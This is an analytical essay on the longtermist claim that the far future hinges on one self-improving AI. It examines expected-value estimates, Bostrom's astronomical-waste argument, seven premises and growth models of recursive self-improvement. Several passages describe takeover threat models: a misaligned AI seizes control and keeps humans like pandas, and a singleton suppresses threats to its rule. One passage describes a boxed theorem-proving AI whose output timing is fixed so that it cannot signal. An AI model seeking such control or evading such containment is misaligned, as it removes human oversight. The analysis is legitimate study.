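# Does the value of the far future depend on one self-improving AI? The claim, its premises and what it means for setting priorities

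## The claim and the terms it uses

The bottleneck claim is that nearly all the value of the long-run future depends on how one self-improving AI system turns out. People who accept it usually conclude that making this system safe outranks every other use of money and effort. The claim comes from moral philosophy and long-range strategy, and it matters most to longtermists, who hold that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. It has also influenced donors. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* attributes part of a shift in charitable giving, from global health and development aid to preventing catastrophe, to the belief that AI will improve itself explosively.

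A donor who gives the same weight to a person living in a million years as to one alive today can pay for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the right goals), pandemic prevention, better institutions or malaria nets. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated the expected value of three of these, which is the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, not counting any effects on later centuries. For pandemics and AI, they multiplied the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the number of future beings they expect. Nobody knows that number to within many orders of magnitude, so they repeated the calculation with three estimates. The lowest assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no digital minds exist.

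| Lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴ future beings) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI row rests on two guesses. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, well below the 1–10% they report as the usual range of expert estimates. They also suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. Each $1 billion would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would lower it by 1 in a trillion, and a trillionth of 10²⁴ lives is a trillion lives. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

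The size of the future lifts AI safety far above the nets, and pandemic prevention too except on the restricted estimate. But it multiplies the value of both long-run causes equally, so it doesn't explain why AI safety beats pandemic prevention by a factor of 5,000 in every column. Most of that factor comes from cost. The authors assume that $1 billion buys the same proportional cut in AI risk that $250 billion of spending on health systems buys in pandemic risk, and they describe the pandemic figure as very conservative. The table omits better institutions. Their main long-run benefit would be a trajectory change, a lasting improvement in how good the future is given that no catastrophe happens, and a count of catastrophes averted doesn't include it. The bottleneck claim offers a principled reason for the ranking that these guesses produce and for leaving institutions out.

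### Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste

The reasoning about size is older than these figures. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Using technology that engineers have at least outlined, a civilisation could extract about 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. Bostrom therefore put the loss at about 10³⁸ potential lives for every century of delay, or 10²⁹ every second. He gave a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and the loss would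 be more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

Bostrom argued from these numbers that safety matters more than speed, even though settling the stars one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. Suppose that a civilisation which settles the stars lasts T years and produces the same value v every year, and that the probability of getting there is p. With a delay of d years, the expected value of the future is p × v × (T − d). Adding one percentage point to p gains about 0.01 × v × T, while the delay loses p × v × d, and the two balance when d = 0.01 × T / p. For a future of a billion years and a p close to 1, that is ten million years; if p is one half, it is twenty million. Anything people do now could plausibly delay settlement by years or decades at most. Bostrom therefore called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", since even a tiny effect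 on the probability of success outweighs any plausible effect on its date.

The sum holds only if value adds up across people and across time without heavy discounting. It also depends on the time of perils hypothesis, the assumption that a civilisation that survives the present dangers will last for roughly a billion years.

Bostrom also considered the view that we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If no living person will see the stars settled, extinction would deprive each of them of perhaps 40 years of life. That would be a terrible loss, but of the same general size as world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk would no longer take priority over everything else. If living people have even a 1% chance of surviving to share in the settled universe, the stakes for them may be astronomical again, but speed would then matter as well as safety,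 because they have to stay alive until the settlement happens. Ranking safety over speed therefore depends on counting the creation of future lives as a good.

*Astronomical waste*, a topic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers often use Bostrom's title for the wrong quantity. Astronomical waste is the value lost if expansion into space is delayed. The value lost if that expansion fails or is flawed is called astronomical stakes, and the bottleneck claim is about this second quantity. The 2003 argument is not specific to AI, since an asteroid or an engineered virus that ended civilisation would prevent the same future lives.

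### Definitions

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. People could survive the second kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the examples of a global totalitarian regime that never ends, and of a misaligned AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value and conserves some humans, as humans have conserved giant pandas.

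A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that surpasses everyone at mathematics or chess but little else does not qualify. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious or well disposed.

Self-improvement, in this debate, means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The classic argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by saying that human survival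 depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Alignment is the work of securing something like that proviso by making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend or ought to intend. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) set out an early programme for this at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposed building AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system rewrites itself, possibly through a million successive changes to its code. Gandhi, they argued, does not want people killed, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill them. A system that can foresee the effects of its own modifications should likewise keep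 the goals it starts with, so its makers must get those goals right at the start. The definition includes "ought to intend" because makers can intend the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that an AI carrying the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes two powers it has. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a singleton can contain many different people and groups pursuing separate aims. Bostrom saw the main danger in a singleton having no neighbours.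 A state that ruins itself can lose people and influence to better-run neighbours, or learn from them, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

### The seven premises

An early version of the bottleneck claim appears at the end of the Singularity Institute's paper. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared humans to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but shaped all later life because it came first. They wrote that the first self-improving AIs might have a similar influence, because the values of future intelligences will shape future civilisations. Fifteen years later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) described a view common among people who expect superintelligence, that humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and then use AI to solve all its other problems. The claim and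 the priority that people draw from it rest on seven premises.

1. A near-best future needs superintelligence. Without it, humanity either dies out in the end or falls far short of what it could achieve.
2. AI that improves AI accelerates sharply, so that the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes little time.
3. One system ends up in control, because whichever is ahead when the acceleration starts pulls out of reach of its rivals.
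4. What that system does lasts. It can copy itself, it does not age, and it can watch for threats to its rule.
5. Outcomes are nearly all or nothing, a thesis that *Beyond Existential Risk* labels Dichotomy: possible futures are either near worthless or very good, with little in between, whatever anyone does.
6. Other problems can be left to the system. Once an aligned superintelligence exists, it will deal with disease, war and bad government better than people can today.
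7. The stakes stay astronomical after allowing for later risk and for doubt about the whole argument.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that one AI system would determine how the far future goes. If humanity could reach a near-best future without superintelligence, the system would be only one of several routes to it. If progress were gradual, or several powers kept each other in check, no single system would control the outcome. If the system's choices wore off after a few centuries, even a ruling superintelligence would shape only a short part of a much longer history.

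A decisive system would not by itself make alignment the only task. The system might do a middling job, and then influencing who directs it and which values they hold would be very valuable. Premise 5 rules out middling outcomes. There might also be problems that people have to settle before the system arrives, or that they could settle better than it would. Under premise 6, those problems can be left to the system. If both premises hold, alignment is the only thing left to fund for a donor who cares about the long run.

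Premise 7 is the reason for ranking that one thing above malaria nets. In the table above, the advantage of AI safety is forty trillion to one on the main estimate and four thousand to one on the restricted estimate. Allowing for later catastrophes, or for the chance that the reasoning is mistaken, reduces it further. According to premise 7, the advantage is still very large after all these reductions.

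Even together, the seven premises give a donor no reason to donate unless money can change the odds. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Greaves and MacAskill address this with an estimate that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes, which does not come from any of the seven premises.

The bottleneck claim also differs from a better-known argument that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Thorstad credits that argument to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his account, fast self-improvement gives one project a decisive advantage, the advantage produces a singleton, and the singleton probably has goals that are bad for people. This argument shares premises 2 and 3 with the bottleneck claim but adds a forecast about the singleton's goals, which the bottleneck claim doesn't need. Nearly all the value of the future could depend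 on one system even if that system had a 90% chance of turning out well, and the remaining 10% chance of a bad outcome would still matter more, in expectation, than anything else a donor could affect.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The bottleneck claim is that nearly all the value of the far future depends on one self-improving AI. This is much stronger than the claim that AI of some kind will matter greatly to the long-run future. People can easily mistake evidence for the weaker claim, such as rapid progress in AI research, for evidence for the stronger one. Rapid progress does not establish how many systems will share power or how long their choices will last, and it is irrelevant to whether middling futures are possible.

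Many critics of the strong claim accept the weak one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the all-or-nothing view, yet they expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The online summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that they would expect progress on that scale even without recursive self-improvement, so their case does not depend on premise 2. They treat alignment as one challenge among many. Whoever controls superintelligence might use it to seize power, new weapons might appear before any aligned system can defend against them, and governments will have to decide what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he now calls his field "AGI preparedness" and takes seriously the prospect of human-level AI within a few years. *Beyond Existential Risk* denies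 that preventing existential catastrophe is all that counts, but it also treats the arrival of such AI as a key moment of lock-in, an event after which some values, institutions or distribution of power stay in place indefinitely. A donor persuaded by these arguments would still put AI near the top of the list, but would have to weigh work on institutions and the distribution of power against work on alignment.

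Other critics grant less. Thorstad argues that the case for explosive self-improvement is too weak to deserve much confidence. He allows that some milder claims about AI and economic growth merit serious consideration, though he calls them highly contentious. Many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about that risk may therefore weaken the case for longtermism itself and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

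## Whether a near-best future needs superintelligence

The first premise is that humanity cannot reach a near-best future without superintelligence. Its supporters argue that a civilisation like today's may be too unstable to last, and that even if unaided humans reached the stars, they might make poor use of them.

### Two stable states

Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, credits the argument from stability to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. They suggest that intelligent life from Earth has two stable states, extinction and superintelligence. If it dies out, new intelligent life will probably not evolve here. If it becomes superintelligent, it will presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics allows. Present civilisation is in neither state and keeps changing, so it will eventually end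 up in one of them. On this argument, intelligent life from Earth can survive in the long run only by becoming superintelligent.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) considered two in-between cases. In the first, civilisation might collapse and recover repeatedly. For that to continue forever, something would have to bring down every advanced society, including those that saw it coming, without ever killing everyone. In the second, technology might level off not far above today's level. Physics permits much more, and if the steps to get there are feasible, having to take many of them would only delay progress. Difficulty would stop progress permanently only if biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all required systems too complex and too intolerant of error to build by trial and error, which Bostrom thought unlikely.

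He concludes that the in-between period is certain to end unless the chance of leaving it falls towards zero fast enough, a condition that the shorter argument omits. Suppose the chance is 1% in every century. After 1,000 centuries, the probability that civilisation is still in between is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose that society becomes more settled, so that the chance halves each century from 1%. The chances then add up to 2% over all of time, and civilisation has a 98% probability of never leaving. Even if the chance stays constant, the wait may be very long. At one in a million per century, it would average 100 million years, and people would be living worthwhile lives throughout.

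Bostrom's own conclusion was also weaker than the claim about superintelligence. He argued that humanity will eventually either die out or become "posthuman", by which he meant that technology or economic growth would radically change the human condition. Vastly longer lives or a vastly larger population could qualify, so a civilisation of trillions of people who live for a thousand years would be posthuman even without superintelligence.

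### Whether a society could refuse for good

People might decide not to build superintelligence. Bostrom listed four difficulties for any permanent refusal to develop technology. Enough people must come to oppose something that currently looks unstoppable. The refusal must bind every country and underground group. It must last for tens of thousands of years or more. And the means of enforcing it, such as mind control or total surveillance, must not change human life so much that the result counts as posthuman. The last difficulty doesn't apply to superintelligence, because a surveillance state could transform human life without ever building one. Bostrom gave such a state, stable and committed to the status quo, as an example of how a plateau might last.

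A long ban is easier to imagine than a permanent one. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, estimated a 10–50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

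Barnett was much more doubtful that a ban could last beyond a few decades. Any country that broke it might become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the gains from defecting are far smaller. Falling costs would also make the ban harder to maintain. Barnett estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ computer operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If the price kept falling at that rate, it would cancel an elevenfold increase in hardware prices caused by an international ban in about seven to ten years. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed, and stopping that progress would mean policing what researchers tell one another. Barnett concluded that maintaining the ban for longer would plausibly require a global police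 state, though he admitted that this depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

A permanent police state would be a third stable state, so the two-state argument is incomplete. The premise that a near-best future needs superintelligence might still hold, since a world under that much surveillance is unlikely to be near-best. The premise would be false if a society could refuse superintelligence forever and still flourish. Barnett's reasoning suggests this would be difficult, but it concerns incentives and costs under present institutions, so it cannot show what people might agree to over thousands of years.

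### The test for alternatives

Arbital uses the two stable states to judge plans that compete with alignment. The dilemma in the entry's title is how Earth-originating intelligent life can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value. Aligning AI is one approach, and making humans more intelligent is another. A rival plan must be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would transform the situation, and its success must open a clear path to almost all the value the future could hold.

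Arbital illustrates this with an AI that only proves theorems. Suppose someone proposes an AI that only answers questions, then realises that it might manipulate the people who read its answers. They therefore restrict it to formal proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics, and run it inside three layers of simulation. A second program, itself proven correct, checks the AI's output and signals 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. It always signals at a fixed time, so the AI cannot send a message by answering early or late. The operators learn only whether the AI proved the theorem they gave it.

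This design may be very safe, but it fails the test because it tells us only that certain theorems have proofs, and nobody has a plan for saving the world that is missing only that knowledge. Even if the design worked, a careless group could still build a misaligned superintelligence, or someone could release an engineered virus.

Arbital lists three developments that could lead to a very good future. Developers might build a fully aligned AI that acts on its own. They might instead build a more limited AI that carries out specific tasks but is powerful enough to stop anyone else from creating a dangerous AI. Or people with enhanced intelligence, possibly working in groups of 64 through brain-computer links, might solve the alignment problem. The limited AI and the enhanced people would not produce a near-best future by themselves, but Arbital includes them because they make a safe route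 to superintelligence much more likely.

Arbital's test is useful for finding complete solutions, but it is a poor guide to spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 saves 10¹⁹ lives. Better screening for engineered viruses might achieve that reduction, but it would fail the test because it would open no clear path to a near-best future. Yet by the same reasoning that makes the far future so important, such screening would be a better use of a donor's money than almost anything else.

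### What humans might achieve alone

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tried to estimate how good the future would be without superintelligence. He sorts outcomes into seven classes, measured over all the space a civilisation from Earth could reach. The last column gives his odds, converted to percentages, for a future in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens or alien machines overrun them.

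| Outcome | How good it is | Humans alone and undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Less good than that, but no worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 7% |
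| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

Soares ranks four scenarios on the scale and guesses that the value drops by a large factor at each step. In the best, humans use aligned superintelligence. In the second, humans never develop advanced AI or radically greater intelligence of their own. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its alignment problem takes over. In the worst, humans build a misaligned superintelligence. He considers the second scenario so unlikely that, for the sake of argument, he imagines a simulation whose operator keeps blocking the technology.

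Humans alone would probably not be left undisturbed. Soares gives them a 50% chance of being overrun by aliens, a 30% chance of being overrun by misaligned AI that aliens built, and a 20% chance of keeping control. He calls these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and they don't come from a model.

Most of the danger in Soares's estimate therefore comes from aliens. He reasons that intelligent life on Earth seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which would make sense if life evolves easily and expanding civilisations soon take the resources that later species would need. But he infers that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, and he imagines a meeting hundreds of millions or billions of years from now. Humanity would need superintelligence by then to defend itself, but that is no reason to have it this century. By Bostrom's calculation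 about delay, even a wait of ten million years would lose little of the future's value, provided that humanity survives it.

If humans keep control, Soares expects some kind of utopia about 82% of the time. He still thinks giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse. These views are compatible because Weak Utopia includes futures that lose anywhere from slightly more than 5% to nearly all of the potential value. He points out that human working memory holds fewer than ten items, while a larger mind might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. He allows that enormous numbers of people, cooperating well and working very slowly, could eventually do a good part of what a superintelligence would do. Any estimate of how much value would still be missing is a guess, because it depends on kinds of minds and experiences that nobody has yet encountered.

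### The fear that nobody will build it

If a near-best future needs superintelligence, never building it would be a disaster. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that all the paths to really great futures lead through machine superintelligence. He had started to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that it is permanently banned. He thought this was unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and he still wanted more concern about AI risk than there was then.

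Longtermists can estimate how much would be lost if humanity gave up advanced AI. Suppose people live on Earth for another 100,000 years, much as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ends humanity. Ten billion people at a time, each living 80 years, comes to about 1.25 × 10¹³ lives. That is roughly one part in 80 billion of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, so stagnation would be almost as great a loss as immediate extinction. But on their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, the same 100,000 years would contain about an eighth of all the lives at stake. The argument therefore depends on a large future beyond Earth or in computers, and on AI being the way to get there.

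That second requirement is hard to establish. Settling other star systems might require autonomous machines to manage self-replicating probes, and protecting Earth from engineered diseases might take more foresight than people have. But these are claims about difficulty, and people can overcome many kinds of difficulty given enough time. Bostrom proposed in 2009 that if research never effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, whichever technologies it develops first. If so, people could eventually reach the stars without AI. They would also eventually be able to build superintelligence, so they would have to keep choosing not to.

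The more persuasive reason for wanting AI is that slow progress leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. In the interview, Bostrom illustrated this with the order in which technologies arrive. If advanced biotechnology comes first, then nanotechnology, then superintelligence, humanity must survive three separate risks. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the other two. Suppose that biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction and that superintelligence built now carries 30%. Building it first gives a 70% chance of survival. Waiting gives 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − r), where r is the risk from superintelligence after the delay. Waiting is therefore better only if it cuts the AI risk by more than half, to below about 14%. If superintelligence built now also carried a 10% risk, waiting would lower the chance of survival even if it made AI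 perfectly safe. Bostrom acknowledged that the real choice is more complicated, because people need time to prepare.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made a more direct case for building superintelligence, but on different moral grounds. He considered only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately rather than never would then raise expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, responded that he finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation offers little support for the bottleneck claim because it gives no weight to future generations.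 Bostrom left an analysis that includes them for later work.

All these arguments also assume that superintelligence could deliver what its supporters hope for. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the proposal to accept worse climate change in the short term so that superintelligence can repair it later, and finds too little reason to believe that a system able to solve major human problems is close. This is an objection to gambling on superintelligence arriving early, but it leaves open whether humanity will need such a system within the next million years.

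### Other routes to greater intelligence

Superintelligent software might not be the only way to get abilities far beyond those of present humans. Bostrom described one alternative, uploading, which means copying a human mind onto a computer. Machines would scan a preserved brain slice by slice, software would reconstruct its network of neurons, and a powerful computer would run the result. If it worked, the copy would have the original person's memory and personality. Copying it again would take minutes or hours, and it might eventually think thousands or millions of times faster than a biological brain. A large group of such copies could do research faster than any human institution could. Drugs, genetic changes and direct links between brains and computers might also raise human intelligence.

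Neither of the main arguments for the premise rules these routes out. Soares's humans-only scenario excludes radical enhancement of human intelligence as well as AI, so the loss he expects comes from lacking greater intelligence from any source. Arbital includes enhanced humans among the ways to reach a very good future, although their role there is to solve alignment. If uploads count as AI, the premise about superintelligence can still be true, but giving a machine the right goals becomes less central because uploads would start with the goals of particular people. Society would have to decide whose minds to copy.

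AI that falls short of superintelligence might also be enough. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines full artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the highest human level. He argues that this combination would allow machines to replace people altogether. A civilisation might instead choose systems that excel in one field, or that are broadly capable but depend on human direction, and use them to cure diseases and design spacecraft. It is unknown whether it could reach a near-best future with such tools, and rivals would be tempted to add the missing autonomy.

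Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Vinding, 2018) notes that people use it both for cognitive power and for the ability to achieve goals in general. If it means the ability to achieve goals, any civilisation that settles thousands of galaxies is superintelligent by definition, and the premise is true but almost trivial. If it means the cognitive power of an AI system, the premise is a substantial claim about which technologies a good future requires, and an argument that relies on the broader meaning doesn't support it.

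### Whether human civilisation is already good enough

Another objection is that superintelligence would add little value even though it would greatly expand what people can do. On this view, a happy and lasting human civilisation is already close to as good as the future can be. Someone might think this because they believe extra people and galaxies add less and less value, or because they value love, friendship and understanding, which do not require larger minds. Barnett questioned an assumption he found in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, that settling two equal galaxies is twice as good as settling one. Without that assumption, humans who never leave the solar system might still achieve most of what matters.

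Soares disagrees. He suspects that his own idea of what makes life worth living is impoverished, and that a friendly superintelligence could guide people to better versions of things like art and adventure. Better forecasts of AI cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about values. Anyone who thinks that value has an upper limit within human reach should reject the first premise. They would still have reason to care about survival, because a civilisation can be happy and still die out in a few centuries.

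Rejecting the upper limit does not by itself show that a near-best future needs superintelligence either. Soares himself expects that ordinary humans with enough freedom and room to expand would eventually settle a great many stars. Someone who values each additional happy life equally could be largely satisfied with that future. To conclude that it falls far short of the best, they must also believe that superintelligence would produce much more value from the same stars.

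### Eventual need and the first system

Even if every near-best future includes superintelligence at some point, nothing follows about the first such system. Every modern city depends on agriculture, but the first farmers did not determine what cities would be like. Humanity could develop superintelligence over centuries, through many systems that different people build, correct and replace. It might also wait ten thousand years before starting. The argument from two stable states does not establish when superintelligence would be developed or how many systems would be involved.

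In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding criticises a similar inference. In his experience, some altruists move quickly from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that they should work on technical safety for a sudden takeoff. He argues that the same belief is compatible with many other practical positions. If AI will shape the future gradually, the laws and institutions that govern it may matter as much as the design of any one system.

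Even people who fear the first system may not expect it to determine how good the future is. Soares distinguishes the easier alignment problem of getting an AI to perform a limited task, stopping others from building dangerous AIs, from the harder problem of giving an AI open-ended goals. If the first system performed its limited task, humanity could take as long as it needed to solve the harder problem, and later decisions would determine most of the future's value. A bad enough failure would prevent humanity from making those decisions, but only if the system could overpower everyone else, which depends on the premises about rapid acceleration and control.

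Soares's current position shows how much the two claims differ. He and Yudkowsky believe that the best futures need superintelligence, but for now they want governments to work to prevent it through a worldwide ban on advanced AI, under a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition.

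## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate sharply

If superintelligence developed over centuries, people could correct early systems long before any of them mattered to the far future. The second premise is that they will have much less time, because AI that improves AI will accelerate sharply. I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such AI. It might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

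Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, according to a note by two researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or that needs no humans. Some feedback already exists, so the premise requires a stronger sense than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that AI keeps speeding up even if companies add no human staff and no chips.

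### A model of the feedback loop

The usual model adapts economist Charles Jones's 1995 account of how research produces growth. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values, extra researchers help less because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

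With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. Suppose instead that AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

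The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into less than four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a result as a sign that something outside the model will take over first. At λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^(0.3) times as long as the one before. AI still does all the research and keeps improving itself, but a thousandfold gain takes three times as long as it would if every doubling were as short as the first.

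The value of 1.2 is generous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes λ to be at most 1, because twice as many researchers rarely make more than twice as much progress. Acceleration then requires β below 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before.

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which puts the ratio at the borderline value of 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the ratio would be about 0.8, and if it grew tenfold, about 2.1.

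Ho and Whitfill put the ratio higher, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that after full automation, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in this way.

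### What could break the loop

The model includes labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If millions of automated researchers had to share that computing power, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their findings were inconclusive.

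Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate sharply depends partly on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, this obstacle is much weaker. Researchers can already sometimes extrapolate from very small runs, but nobody knows how far this can go.

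Some improvements also help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency in the first stage of training rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. If that pattern is inherent to AI, better algorithms will add little until companies have more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more computing power. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms.

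Companies will not keep their hardware fixed. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and this second loop could also cause acceleration. It would take longer, because factories and data centres take time to build.

Another simplification is that β stays constant. The easiest improvements may run out quickly, and some parts of the work may be hard to automate. Suppose training has two necessary steps, and AI keeps making one cheaper but not the other. Once the first step costs almost nothing, further savings on it barely change the total cost, so the acceleration ends. Some improvements can also have a low limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

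*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating more copies of an AI as a substitute for better researchers. If quantity could replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. In the basic model, only the second improves. This makes the model less reliable as a prediction, but it also leaves out a source of acceleration, because AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient.

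Each cycle of improvement also takes time. Large training runs can take three months or more. In the λ = 1.2 case, the sixth doubling takes three months, and later ones would take less time than a training run of that length. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving a model they have already trained, though probably not without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that ability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless cycle length shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential with cycles of a fixed length, because each cycle can bring a larger proportional gain than the last. The paper describes a plausible path on which AI shortens the cycle, progress settles into much faster exponential growth, and ability finally levels off.

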